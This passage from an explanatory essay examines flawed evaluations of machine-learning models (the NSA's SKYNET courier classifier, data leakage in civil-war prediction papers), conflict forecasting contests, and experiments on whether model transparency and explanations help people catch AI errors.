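Being under surveillance is very different from being a courier. If the chance figures refer to all 55 million numbers, about 70,000 were already tasked for surveillance, surely far more than the number of couriers al-Qaeda's leaders had. According to The Intercept, the visible part of the list included people supposedly linked to al-Qaeda and the Taliban, but also members of Pakistan's own spy agency and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist". A Sikh militant is very unlikely to carry messages for al-Qaeda, so flagging one should count as a false alarm in a search for couriers, but the researchers counted it as a success.

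The measure is also partly circular. Analysts may have put many of these people under surveillance because of how they travelled, and the forest ranked people largely on the same basis. Suppose a third of the 70,000 tasked numbers belonged to the 1% of users who travelled most, about 550,000 people. Picking 500 of those people at random would yield about 21 tasked numbers, as many as the better forest found. A method that could not tell couriers from other frequent travellers could therefore have scored just as well.

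The circularity is only partial because the forest did not use the surveillance list as an input. It found 21 tasked numbers, when fewer than one would be expected by chance, so it had picked up something that also interested analysts. If the analysts' suspicions had come from informants or captured documents, the overlap would be real confirmation. But the slides give no reasons for the surveillance, so we cannot tell how much of the overlap was independent.

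The rise from 5 to 21 is even harder to interpret. The researchers kept the extra training numbers only if their travel looked "interesting" in an NSA tracking tool, so the forest learned partly from analysts' existing idea of how couriers travel. Its results then seemed to confirm that idea. Numbers that appeared in NSA reports about couriers were also likely to be under surveillance already. Nothing in the slides indicates that the researchers removed these numbers before counting, so some of the 21 may have been numbers the forest was trained on as examples of couriers.

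A better test would have mixed top-ranked numbers that were not under surveillance with numbers belonging to other frequent travellers. Investigators could then have examined them all without seeing the scores, using evidence other than phone records. The researchers did look at top-ranked numbers that were not under surveillance, but they reported that many had "interesting travel patterns", which is what the forest had selected them for.

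### The journalist near the top of the list

One slide names Ahmad Zaidan, then Islamabad bureau chief of the Qatari-funded news network Al Jazeera, as the "probable" match for the highest-scoring number among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore. He is often described as the program's top result overall, which the slide does not show. The slide includes his photograph and a terrorist watch-list number, and labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood who "works for Al Jazeera".

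Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group, and the NSA declined to explain the label. The Intercept pointed out that he already had a watch-list number, so the government had apparently suspected him before SKYNET scored his phone. Peter Bergen, an American journalist who had also interviewed bin Laden, called Zaidan "a first class journalist". Letters found after bin Laden's death are consistent with Zaidan being a reporter with unusual access. In them, bin Laden told his deputies to get Zaidan's questions for a documentary, and worried that someone might be tracking Zaidan without his knowledge.

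In a sense, the forest had performed the task the researchers set. Zaidan travelled to meet militants and had received bin Laden's taped messages for broadcast, and a reporter and a courier can look much the same in phone records. His job was an innocent explanation for suspicious behaviour, like the backup that explained a large transfer from a company's server. A Bayesian network could have included occupation as a variable, but the forest had only phone metadata. Feature attribution would not have solved this, since it would probably have pointed to his travel and calls, which an analyst looking for couriers would consider good reasons to suspect him.

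The forest's data lacked Zaidan's job, but the analysts knew it because it was on the slide. In a pairing, the human is supposed to catch this kind of error. It is unclear from the slides whether anyone considered that his job might explain his travel, but they present him as a finding, with no warning that he might be a false alarm. His existing watch-list entry may have made the score seem like confirmation. The trial did not measure how often analysts caught the forest's errors, so we cannot tell from Zaidan's case how common such mistakes were.

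The NSA planned for human review. Its second leaked presentation, *SKYNET: Applying Advanced Cloud-based Behavior Analytics* (2015), lists the courier models among many other tools, including searches for phones that only receive calls or often change SIM cards. One slide calls for a "human in the loop" to evaluate and prioritise travel reports. But these reports came from the same kind of phone records as the forest's scores, so if an analyst checks a suspicious traveller's movements and agrees with the forest, that agreement adds little evidence.

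### Criticism of the test and the NSA's use of it

Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, criticised the trial in an interview with the technology site Ars Technica. He said that seven cases were very few, and that the results were worthless if the NSA had tested the model on its training records. Mic's *The NSA's Skynet Is Sounding More and More Like the Skynet* quotes him as calling an assessment made without held-out data "ridiculously optimistic".

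The NSA did hold out each courier in turn, as Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* notes in its summary of Ball's account. The slides don't show whether the researchers also held out the 100,000 random numbers. If they used the same numbers for training and for measuring false alarms, the forest had been trained to classify those numbers as innocent, and it would probably have raised more false alarms among the other 54.9 million. This would be data leakage, in which information unavailable at prediction time makes a model look better than it is. Leakage also affected a well-known attempt to predict civil wars. The courier data could have leaked too. If one courier used two of the seven phones, holding out one would have left the other in the training data.

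Defenders of the program replied that this was an exploratory study. The final slide describes the results as preliminary, with much work remaining. An agency looking for al-Qaeda's leaders also has good reason to follow couriers rather than kill them. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* considers it unlikely that SKYNET selected targets by itself, and more likely that such programs were one of several sources for human analysts and commanders. No public evidence shows that SKYNET's scores alone led to a strike.

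That answers the most alarming press reports, but it does not show that the scores were harmless. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". Just Security warns that uncertainty enters at several stages when many people and systems contribute to a decision, and that agencies put far more resources into identifying targets than into confirming that people are civilians. A commander might then treat the score, the travel report and the watch-list entry as three separate reasons for suspicion, although all three could be based on the same journeys.

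### The court case and later developments

In March 2017, Zaidan and Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist working in Syria, sued the US government, claiming that it had put them on a list of people it might kill. In 2018, a district court dismissed Zaidan's claims for lack of standing, meaning he had not shown an injury that would entitle him to sue. The court assumed that he had been on a SKYNET list but found nothing to connect such a list to decisions to kill. SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET* instead says the claims were dismissed because he had moved to Qatar. It also says the program created the "Kill List", but no public evidence supports that claim.

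Zaidan did not appeal. Kareem, who said he had narrowly escaped five air strikes in 2016, proceeded with his case until the government invoked the state secrets privilege and the district court dismissed it in 2019. The appeals court ordered dismissal on different grounds in January 2021. Henderson wrote for the court in *Kareem v. Haspel* (2021) that Kareem had not plausibly shown that the strikes were American or aimed at him. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that November, as the human rights group Reprieve reported in *US Supreme Court rejects journalist Bilal Abdul Kareem's 'kill list' lawsuit* (2021). No court therefore ruled on SKYNET's accuracy or on how the NSA used it.

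Jordan Daily reported that Zaidan became media adviser to Syria's transitional president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, in August 2025. *Presidential media adviser visits SANA on first anniversary of the Agency's relaunch* (Eyon, 2026) shows that he still held the post a year later. Al-Sharaa once led al-Qaeda's Syrian branch, but working for him in 2025 is not evidence that Zaidan belonged to al-Qaeda in 2012. The NSA did not respond when SPYSCAPE asked whether it was still using SKYNET or a variation of it.

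## The random forest that seemed to predict civil wars

Civil wars are publicly recorded, unlike the NSA's couriers, so it should be easy to check whether a model can predict them. In 2016, the political scientist David Muchlinski and three colleagues reported in the journal *Political Analysis* that a random forest predicted civil wars far better than logistic regression, the standard method in their field. Other researchers soon cited the result prominently, but the forest's advantage was later found to result from faults in the test.

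The data covered 7,140 country-years (one country in one year) between 1945 and 2000. A civil war began in 116 of them, or 1.6%. The forest used 90 variables, such as agricultural exports as a share of GDP, and was tested against three older, well-known logistic regression models. *Comparing Random Forest with Logistic Regression for Predicting Class-Imbalanced Civil War Onset* (Wang, 2018) reports AUCs of 0.91 for the forest and 0.77, 0.80 and 0.82 for the regression models.

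### Accuracy when wars are rare

As with network alerts, overall accuracy means little at this base rate, because a model that always predicted peace would be right 98.4% of the time. Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Seeing the Forest through the Trees* that logistic regression gets its high accuracy this way, and they preferred the AUC.

But a model with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms. The area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC) is a stricter measure, which averages a model's precision over all levels of recall. A perfect model scores 1, while random guessing scores about the base rate, here 0.016. Wang calculated a PR-AUC of only 0.14 for the forest with the AUC of 0.91.

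The forest's probabilities were also far too high. They averaged 33.6%, which would imply about 2,400 new civil wars in the data instead of 116. This is probably because the researchers dropped most of the peaceful years from the training data so that the forest wouldn't learn to always predict peace. That can help a model rank cases, but someone then has to correct its probabilities. An analyst could have caught the error from the output alone, since the typical country does not have a one-in-three chance of a new civil war every year.

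### What the critics found

At the end of 2018, *Political Analysis* published two critiques of the paper, one by Wang and one by two researchers at the University of Mannheim. Both concerned cross-validation, in which researchers divide the data into, say, ten parts, train the model on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been the test set.

Wang noticed that one of the paper's graphs did not match the reported AUC, which is the area under a curve drawn in a square with sides of length 1. The paper gave the forest's AUC as 0.91, but the area under the curve in the graph was visibly larger, at 0.97. The researchers had used cross-validation to choose the forest's settings, but had then trained it on all the data and drawn the graph from its predictions for the same data. Wang's corrected graphs showed that the forest missed a substantial number of wars it had seemed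 to catch.

In *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong and What to Do About it*, Neunhoeffer and Sternberg tried such a procedure on random noise to show how badly it can mislead. They generated 2,000 cases, about 5% of them positive, with 90 predictors unrelated to the outcome, so a model could beat chance only by luck. A forest tested on fresh cases scored close to chance, but when they scored a forest on the cases it had learned from, it appeared to predict the noise. On the civil war data, the same mistake produced a PR-AUC of 0.43. When they trained the forest on the years up to 1989 and tested it on 1990 to 2000, the PR-AUC was 0.07.

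The worst fault was in a separate test on years after 2000. The 2016 paper reported that the forest had correctly predicted nine of twenty new civil wars, while logistic regression had predicted none. Both critiques found that the researchers' posted code did not run this test. The file for the later years lacked many of the variables the forest needed. The code instead drew 737 of the forest's predictions for the old data at random and compared them with what happened in the new country-years. The prediction used for a country in 2005 might therefore have been made for another country in 1962. Some of these randomly drawn predictions matched real wars because the forest gave high probabilities so often.

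### The authors' reply

Muchlinski and colleagues conceded two significant errors. The graphs were wrong, as Wang had said, although the AUC of 0.91 in the text was the cross-validated figure. They said they had run the test on later years, but that a member of the team had posted the wrong code and data and then lost parts of the originals. They rebuilt the code and data from scratch and got results very similar to the published ones. They wrote, "We regret these mistakes, and we stand by our findings."

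They also objected to dividing the data at 1989, because the end of the Cold War changed the pattern of civil wars unusually sharply. That may well have hurt the forest's score, but a real forecaster in 1989 would have faced the same change. They did have support from Wang's corrected analysis, in which the forest still did much better than logistic regression. Wang had done even better with boosted trees, which are decision trees built in sequence so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Michael Colaresi and Zuhaib Mahmood had also reported in 2017 that forests beat logistic regression, using data divided at 1989. A reader could reasonably have concluded that the 2016 paper was right despite its careless errors.

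### How the outcomes leaked into the test

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) reran the analyses in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* and came to a different conclusion. From 124 papers, they selected the 12 that focused on predicting civil war, tested models on separate data, and had complete code and data available. They found errors in only the four papers that claimed complex models, such as random forests and boosted trees, beat logistic regression. All four had data leakage.

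An appendix to Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), an earlier version of the study, gives these AUCs for three of the papers. The first row is for the test on years after 2000.

| Paper | Best complex model, as reported | Best complex model, corrected | Best logistic regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
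| Wang | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

In Muchlinski's case, the leak came from how the researchers handled missing values. More than 95% of the values in the test data were missing, which the paper did not mention, and 70 of the 90 variables had no values there at all. The researchers used software that estimates each missing value from the rest of the data. They ran it on the training and test data together and let it use the outcome, war or peace, to make its estimates.

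Suppose that in the training data, agricultural exports averaged 12% of GDP in years when a war began and 6% in peaceful years. The forest learns to associate high exports with war. In the test data, the export figure is missing for all four cases.

| Test case | What happened | Exports, filled in using the outcome | Exports, filled in without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | War | 12% | 6.1% |
| 2 | Peace | 6% | 6.1% |
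| 3 | Peace | 6% | 6.1% |
| 4 | War | 12% | 6.1% |

With the figures in the third column, the forest gets every case right, although nobody knows anything about exports in these countries, because the filled-in values reveal the outcomes. With the figures in the last column, which are the average of all the training years, it cannot tell the cases apart. Someone forecasting next year's wars could only use the average, because the outcomes do not exist yet.

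Kapoor and Narayanan confirmed the effect in a simulation with one predictor. They deleted between 0 and 95% of its values and filled the gaps with the same software. The more values they deleted, the more accurate the forest appeared, even though losing data can only make genuine prediction harder.

The leak also favoured forests over logistic regression. The software's filled-in values for peaceful years fell within a very narrow range, and a forest can learn that values in that range mean peace. Logistic regression gives each variable a single weight, so it can only learn that higher values make war more likely or less likely.

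The corrected results remove the evidence that forests have a large advantage in predicting civil wars, but they don't prove that forests are bad at it. The corrected 0.64 comes from a test set with 95% of its values missing, which Kapoor and Narayanan themselves warn is a poor basis for measuring anything. The number of wars is also small, though not as small as the number of couriers in the NSA's test, which was seven. In another of the 12 papers, the test period contained only 11 new wars, and the model's AUC of 0.85 had a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95. Nine of the 12 papers gave no measure of uncertainty when they compared models. The differences of 0.04 or less between the last two columns of the table of AUCs could easily be due to chance.

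### Why expert readers missed it

Many qualified people had examined this work. One of the journal's reviewers had rightly asked for a test on later years, and the revised paper included a table that seemed to provide one. The journal checked the replication files before publication. Neunhoeffer and Sternberg found several faults, which they say were very hard to identify from the paper and became apparent only when they read it alongside the code. But neither critique identified the leak, which was still in the code that Muchlinski and colleagues posted with their reply.

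Wang found one error in the forest's evaluation but inherited another by training the boosted trees on data whose missing values Muchlinski's team had already filled in. Colaresi and Mahmood had used the same file. Because all three papers relied on the same flawed data, their apparent agreement was not independent confirmation.

Explaining the forest's predictions would not have exposed the problem either. The forest ranked agricultural exports as the most important variable. An expert would have found this reassuring, because poverty and dependence on exporting raw commodities are both familiar explanations of civil war. But the fault lay in the values that the software had filled in. The export figures for war and peace separated cleanly only among those values, and overlapped heavily in the original data. SHAP scores would probably have highlighted the same variable, because the forest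 did rely on it.

Expert knowledge is more useful against another type of leakage, in which one of the variables is a stand-in for the outcome. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for it. The fourth civil war paper, by Aaron Kaufman, Peter Kraft and Maya Sen, had this fault because some of its variables could change as a result of a war. After correction, none of its models beat a rule that repeated the previous year's outcome. A stand-in is likely to rank high on a list of important variables, and a specialist who sees it there can ask whether anyone would have known its value before the war.

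### Model information sheets

The problem extends beyond political science. Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews that had found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers in all. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* site had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. In computer security, a review of 30 papers found such pitfalls in 22.

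As a remedy, Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers complete a model information sheet for every scientific claim that depends on a model's performance. Its 21 questions require them to argue three things:

- The test data played no part in preparing, choosing or training the model.
- Every variable is one the model could legitimately use for the prediction.
- The test cases represent the cases that the claim is about.

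Muchlinski's team would have had to explain how they filled in the missing values, and a reviewer who knew the subject could have objected. Kapoor and Narayanan report that the sheets would have exposed the leak in all four civil war papers, but they already knew what was wrong with those papers. A reviewer would find it harder to spot a leak in a sheet written by someone who believed there was none.

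They acknowledge other limits. Nobody can verify a sheet without the code and data, and a false statement in one may wrongly reassure people. Subtle leaks may still get through in a field where neither authors nor reviewers know much about machine learning. An intelligence agency that keeps its code and data secret would need a separate internal team to rerun the analysis, since outsiders with only the sheet would have to take the developers' word for it.

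### Forecasting wars that have not happened yet

The surest protection against leaked outcomes is to collect forecasts before the outcomes exist. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this kind organised by VIEWS, an early-warning system developed by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University. In late June 2024, 13 teams submitted forecasts for each month from July 2024 to June 2025. Muchlinski was one of the entrants. The teams predicted deaths in conflicts involving a government, either by country or for squares about 55 kilometres wide across Africa and the Middle East.

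Each forecast gave probabilities for a range of death tolls, so that it could convey a small risk of catastrophe. The main score compares the whole forecast with the actual death toll, and lower is better. For example, a forecast with a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 100 deaths scores 1 (0.1² × 100) if nobody dies and 81 (0.9² × 100) if 100 people do.

The organisers also entered simple forecasts as baselines. One predicts no deaths anywhere. Another, called "conflictology", uses a place's monthly death tolls from the past year as the possible tolls for each future month. Such baselines are hard to beat. In the previous VIEWS contest, most models did worse than a forecast of no change. By February 2025, more than halfway through the live test, PRIO reported that conflictology was leading both the country and the local rankings.

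A team at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich ranked first for local forecasts in the live test, but the ranking included only the teams' entries, not the baselines. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's model. In the version that covers the whole region, a random forest estimates the chance of any deaths in a square, and a second tree-based model estimates how many. The paper also reports scores for six earlier years, with each year's forecasts based only on data from before that year began.

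| Year | No deaths anywhere | Past year's deaths in the square and its neighbours | Forest-based model | Improvement on "no deaths" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.144 | 0.147 | 0.130 | 10% |
| 2019 | 0.115 | 0.107 | 0.101 | 12% |
| 2020 | 0.132 | 0.123 | 0.118 | 11% |
| 2021 | 0.940 | 0.928 | 0.925 | 2% |
| 2022 | 1.138 | 1.131 | 1.127 | 1% |
| 2023 | 0.224 | 0.250 | 0.215 | 4% |

The model had the best score every year, but sometimes by a very small margin. Mittermaier and colleagues argue that the margins understate its value. Fewer than 0.4% of squares have any deaths in an average month, so most of each score comes from places where every method correctly predicts no deaths. In their simulations, small differences in score reflected sizeable differences in prediction quality. Their argument is plausible, but a government that wants warnings about particular places would still need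 to know how often those warnings are right.

They also tried logistic regression for the first step and found that it did two to three times worse. Forests may have a real advantage on this problem, where the training data contain over four million monthly records instead of 7,140 country-years. But the task is different, because much of it is predicting where existing violence will continue.

Other recent models show a similar pattern. *From Newswire to Nexus* (2025) tested language models that forecast conflict from news reports. At short range, the better ones clearly beat a baseline drawn from past conflict, but at six months they were barely ahead of it. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares a new model with forecasts that VIEWS had published in advance for 2022 and 2023. Those forecasts are a demanding benchmark, but the comparison is uneven because the new model's developers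 could already know what had happened in those years.

ACLED, which records political violence around the world, publishes weekly forecasts along with the accuracy of its earlier ones (ACLED, *CAST methodology*). ACLED (2025) found that five of the countries with at least 20 violent events in May 2025 came within 5% of the forecast. The system predicted too few events in India, Palestine and Ukraine and too many in Iraq. Publishing these errors lets users see where to be careful, but the number of close forecasts does not show whether the system is more accurate than a simple rule.

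Outbreaks in previously peaceful places remain the hardest to predict. PRIO reported that VIEWS forecast the most battle deaths for 2026 in Ukraine, Palestine and Israel, Sudan, Pakistan and Nigeria, all of which already had serious armed conflicts. Mittermaier and colleagues show a case that their own model missed. It estimated the chance of any deaths in a part of Cameroon near the Nigerian border at below 1%, but a significant number of people died there.

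## Laboratory tests of whether a visible model helps people spot its errors

An analyst who uses a model every day has to notice when a particular prediction is wrong, whereas the experts who examined the civil war papers were looking for faults in a test. Laboratory experiments can measure how well people spot wrong predictions, because the researchers know which ones are wrong. Most participants have been members of the public doing everyday tasks.

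### Pricing apartments with a visible or a hidden model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with a total of 3,800 people. Participants priced apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear regression, a model that adds a fixed amount for each unit of each feature. This one added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot.

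The first experiment had 1,250 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. The researchers randomly divided them into five groups of about 250. Two groups saw the amounts the model added up to predict a price (a visible model), and two saw only the price (a hidden model). In each pair, one group's model used two features and the other's used eight. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two models predicted the same price for all but one of the apartments tested, so differences between the four groups with a model came from how the researchers presented it.

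After practising on ten apartments, participants priced 12 new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own price. The first ten of the 12 were typical. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, which made the model's price too high. The researchers had invented the stranger of the two, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet.

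The experiment separately measured whether people could predict the model's output, whether they followed it when they should, and whether they noticed when it was badly wrong. The 2021 version of the paper gives these averages for the typical apartments.

| | Visible, 2 features | Visible, 8 features | Hidden, 2 features | Hidden, 8 features | No model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in guessing the model's prediction | $132,000 | $261,000 | $206,000 | $239,000 | – |
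| Gap between own price and the model's | $155,000 | $164,000 | $144,000 | $151,000 | – |
| Error in own price | $233,000 | $248,000 | $232,000 | $234,000 | $331,000 |

People who saw the small model could predict its output much better than other participants could, but they followed it no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model followed theirs. Having any model made people's price estimates much more accurate. The model alone was even more accurate, so on typical apartments people would have done better to accept its estimate every time.

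People who could see the model stayed closer to its inflated price for the apartment with three bathrooms, valuing it at about $1.43 million on average, compared with about $1.3 million among people whose model was hidden. For the other odd apartment, which had one bedroom and two bathrooms, visibility made no significant difference to how far people moved from the model's price, although their own prices were less accurate. People with no model priced that apartment better than people with one. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth to match the rest of the country, gave similar results.

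This result is a problem for Rudin's case for readable models, because her main complaint about explanations is that they are inaccurate stand-ins for the model, and here people saw the model itself. The result probably also applies to feature attribution, since people could work out how much each feature added to the price, which is similar to what SHAP scores show for a random forest. It is less informative about Bayesian networks, where the reader has to follow arrows and tables. The study compared average prices, so it does not give an error detection rate.

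### Information overload and a warning that helped

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is information overload, since the model's details may have distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. The second is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. Participants set their own price with their guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. People who could see the model accurately guessed its prediction, which was too high. People who couldn't see the model guessed lower, apparently because they wrongly assumed it would account for the layout.

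In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all 12 apartments before learning there would be a model, then saw its predictions and revised their prices. This time, making the model visible did no harm, perhaps because people had already looked closely at each apartment.

The fourth experiment tested the overload explanation directly. Its 800 participants did not have to guess the model's prediction, which removed that anchor. Half saw a red message about an apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers also added a more extreme case, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. The average prices were as follows.

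| | Visible model, no warning | Hidden model, no warning | Visible model, warning | Hidden model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet | $1.43 million | $1.32 million | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet | $1.03 million | $0.92 million | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without the warning, people who saw the model priced both apartments about $110,000 higher than people who did not. With the warning, the gap disappeared for the first apartment and was no longer statistically significant for the second. The harm occurred even when people made no guess, so anchoring on a guess cannot be the whole explanation.

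Overload could explain these results, but the researchers did not track where people looked or ask them to think aloud, and two amounts of money are not much to take in. The experiments give mixed support to another possible explanation, that seeing the model made people trust it more. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature model reported slightly more confidence in it than people with the hidden eight-feature model. This difference did not recur in the second experiment, although the harm did.

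The warning worked, but the researchers already knew which apartments the model would misprice. For real use, they suggest training a second model to flag unusual cases. A security team could do this for logins that combine features rarely seen together in the training data. Such a filter can only detect oddities in the data it has, so it could not have used Ahmad Zaidan's job, which was not in the NSA's phone records.

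### Explanations that make all advice more convincing

Many earlier studies had found that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these studies was better at the task than the people, so people could improve just by following it more often. In each of the eight studies they list, the AI would have done better alone than the people and the AI did together.

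They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was an older type of language model, trained to classify text or choose an answer. It was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions. The study recruited 1,626 people, and about 100 in each group completed the task. Participants who judged reviews earned five cents for each correct answer and a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they could not reach just by copying the AI.

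Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short argument for the answer to a law question. On the beer reviews, unaided people scored 82%. Those who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, better than either people or the AI alone, and those who also saw an explanation scored 88%.

This near-identical total combined two opposite effects. On beer reviews and law questions, an explanation of the AI's chosen answer made people more likely to agree with it whether it was right or wrong, so they were more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. In the earlier example of two analysts with equal scores, explanations like these would make Analyst B behave more like Analyst A, who accepted nearly everything. Having a person rather than the software choose the highlighted phrases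 did not significantly improve the scores.

Book reviews were an exception. People did 5% better on the AI's mistakes when they saw an explanation of its answer. Most of those mistakes were easy for people to recognise, and the participants may have learned to rely on the AI less.

Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people arguments for two answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their final answers were not significantly more accurate.

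*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar imbalance in an experiment that did not test explanations. It used 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. The model was right on 46 and wrong on 76. Seeing the model's two leading answers made people much more accurate on the questions it got right, but not meaningfully more accurate on those it got wrong. Another group answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answers and did not show the same imbalance.

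### Deciding before seeing the advice

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos argue that people seldom study each explanation, because it takes effort. Instead, people form a general opinion of the AI, and may take the presence of an explanation as a sign that it is competent. The researchers tested interrupting this habit as a remedy.

On Mechanical Turk, 199 people looked at pictures of meals. They had to pick out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI gave advice that identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Its explanations, which the researchers designed to be comparable to SHAP scores, gave the estimated cut in carbohydrates and the similarity in flavour. Some people saw the advice and explanation immediately. Others first had to either make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button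 to ask for the advice.

When the AI named the wrong ingredient, people responded as follows.

| | Named the right ingredient | Followed the AI | Made a different mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice shown immediately | 8% | 64% | 27% |
| Own choice, wait or click first | 27% | 48% | 26% |
| No AI | 49% | – | 51% |

The interruptions raised the share of wrong advice that people overruled from about 36% to 52%. But about half of those who overruled it then chose another wrong ingredient. People who never saw the AI still did much better on these questions than either group that saw it.

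Across all questions, people named the right ingredient about as often with the interruptions (57%) as without them (56%). Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these figures imply that accuracy on the other three quarters fell from about 72% to 67%. The interruptions helped people catch the AI's errors but also led them to reject some of its good advice. That tradeoff may be worthwhile when a false alarm could lead to an air strike, but not when each mistake wastes only a few minutes.

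The three interruptions did not differ significantly, so the study does not show that deciding first works better than waiting. When the AI was wrong, people also tended to do worst with the designs they liked and trusted most, so an agency that chose its software based on analysts' preferences might choose badly. Buçinca and colleagues report that people who enjoy mental effort benefited more. These people did improve more at getting both ingredients right, but both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient to remove.

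People who decide before seeing a model's prediction can still be influenced by its earlier ones. In a pilot for the third apartment experiment, people priced each apartment before seeing the model's prediction for it, but they had already seen the model price earlier apartments. Those with the visible two-feature model began giving first answers closer to its predictions, apparently because they had learned its rules. The same could happen in a confirmation tree, where a person and a machine answer separately, if the person has used a readable machine for months, and their agreement would then be weaker evidence than it appears.

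A person's first answer is still useful for measuring reliance, but only when it differs from the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* points out that if the two match, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the machine or already thought the same.

A doctoral dissertation on automation bias in military cyber intelligence, deposited on Zenodo, tested more active ways of making people think. Its 156 participants worked on simulated problems involving intercepted signals, geographic imagery or public sources. It compared three methods with a control group: questioning the AI's advice as an opponent would, thinking of alternative scenarios, and using aids for reasoning with probabilities. Adversarial questioning worked best, raising accuracy by 13 percentage points over the control group, and it helped more when the evidence was ambiguous.

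That is an effect of 1.3 standard deviations, about twice the effect that Buçinca's interruptions had on finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong. The study had four groups of about 39 people, so it needs to be repeated before an agency relies on it. The gain is also in accuracy, which can come from catching more of the AI's errors or from accepting more of its good advice. The dissertation also reports that analysts and AI together had a detection rate of 71% in 50 simulated attack exercises, compared with 46% for analysts alone and 39% for AI alone. If an attack counted as detected whenever either of them noticed it, and their misses were independent, the expected rate would be 67%. A high detection rate is less impressive if it comes with many false alarms.

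### When checking is cheaper than doing the task again

Defenders of explanations can accept nearly all of these results and still argue that the researchers tested the wrong kind of explanation. If people skip the check because it takes effort, an explanation should help when checking it is much easier than doing the task.

Finding a way through a large maze may take several minutes, but if a machine draws its proposed route, anyone can see at once whether the line crosses a wall. Highlighted words in a beer review are harder to check, because a person can only tell whether they represent the whole review fairly by reading the rest of it, which is the original task. The apartment model was little better. Someone who knows that it adds $350,000 for each bathroom still doesn't know what a third bathroom is worth in a tiny apartment. The red warning, however, could be checked with one glance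 at the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms.

The same distinction applies to security work. Suppose an analyst needs 15 minutes to judge an alert from scratch. If SHAP scores show that a random forest flagged a login mainly because it came from a new country, the analyst can look for a travel booking in one minute. If the highest scores belong to a dozen obscure network traffic statistics, the analyst has nothing simple to look up and must either investigate fully or accept the forest's classification unchecked. In a Bayesian network, an analyst who knows the backup schedule can check the probability related to it without redoing the calculation, but checking whether an arrow is missing takes much longer.

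There is some indirect evidence that effort matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, though the effort of fixing an error is slightly different from the effort of finding one. People with a more favourable attitude to AI also made fewer corrections, so making checks easy may not be enough for those who see no need to check.

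An easy check also catches only the errors that the explanation exposes, which did not include the leak in the civil war data.

### What the meta-analyses found

The analysis of 106 experiments that Mishra and colleagues cite is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). This meta-analysis pools 370 comparisons published between January 2020 and June 2023. Its measure, Hedges' g, is in standard deviations, like the delta in the BARD experiments.

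People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The loss was slightly greater, at 0.27, for tasks where people chose among fixed options, as most warning and triage systems require. Open-ended tasks such as writing showed a gain of 0.19, but it was not statistically significant.

When people were better than the AI, combining them beat either alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. One group of researchers used the same method on several tasks, including two on which the AI was right 73% of the time.

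| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. For example, people who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for overruling an AI that usually can. On average, neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference to performance.

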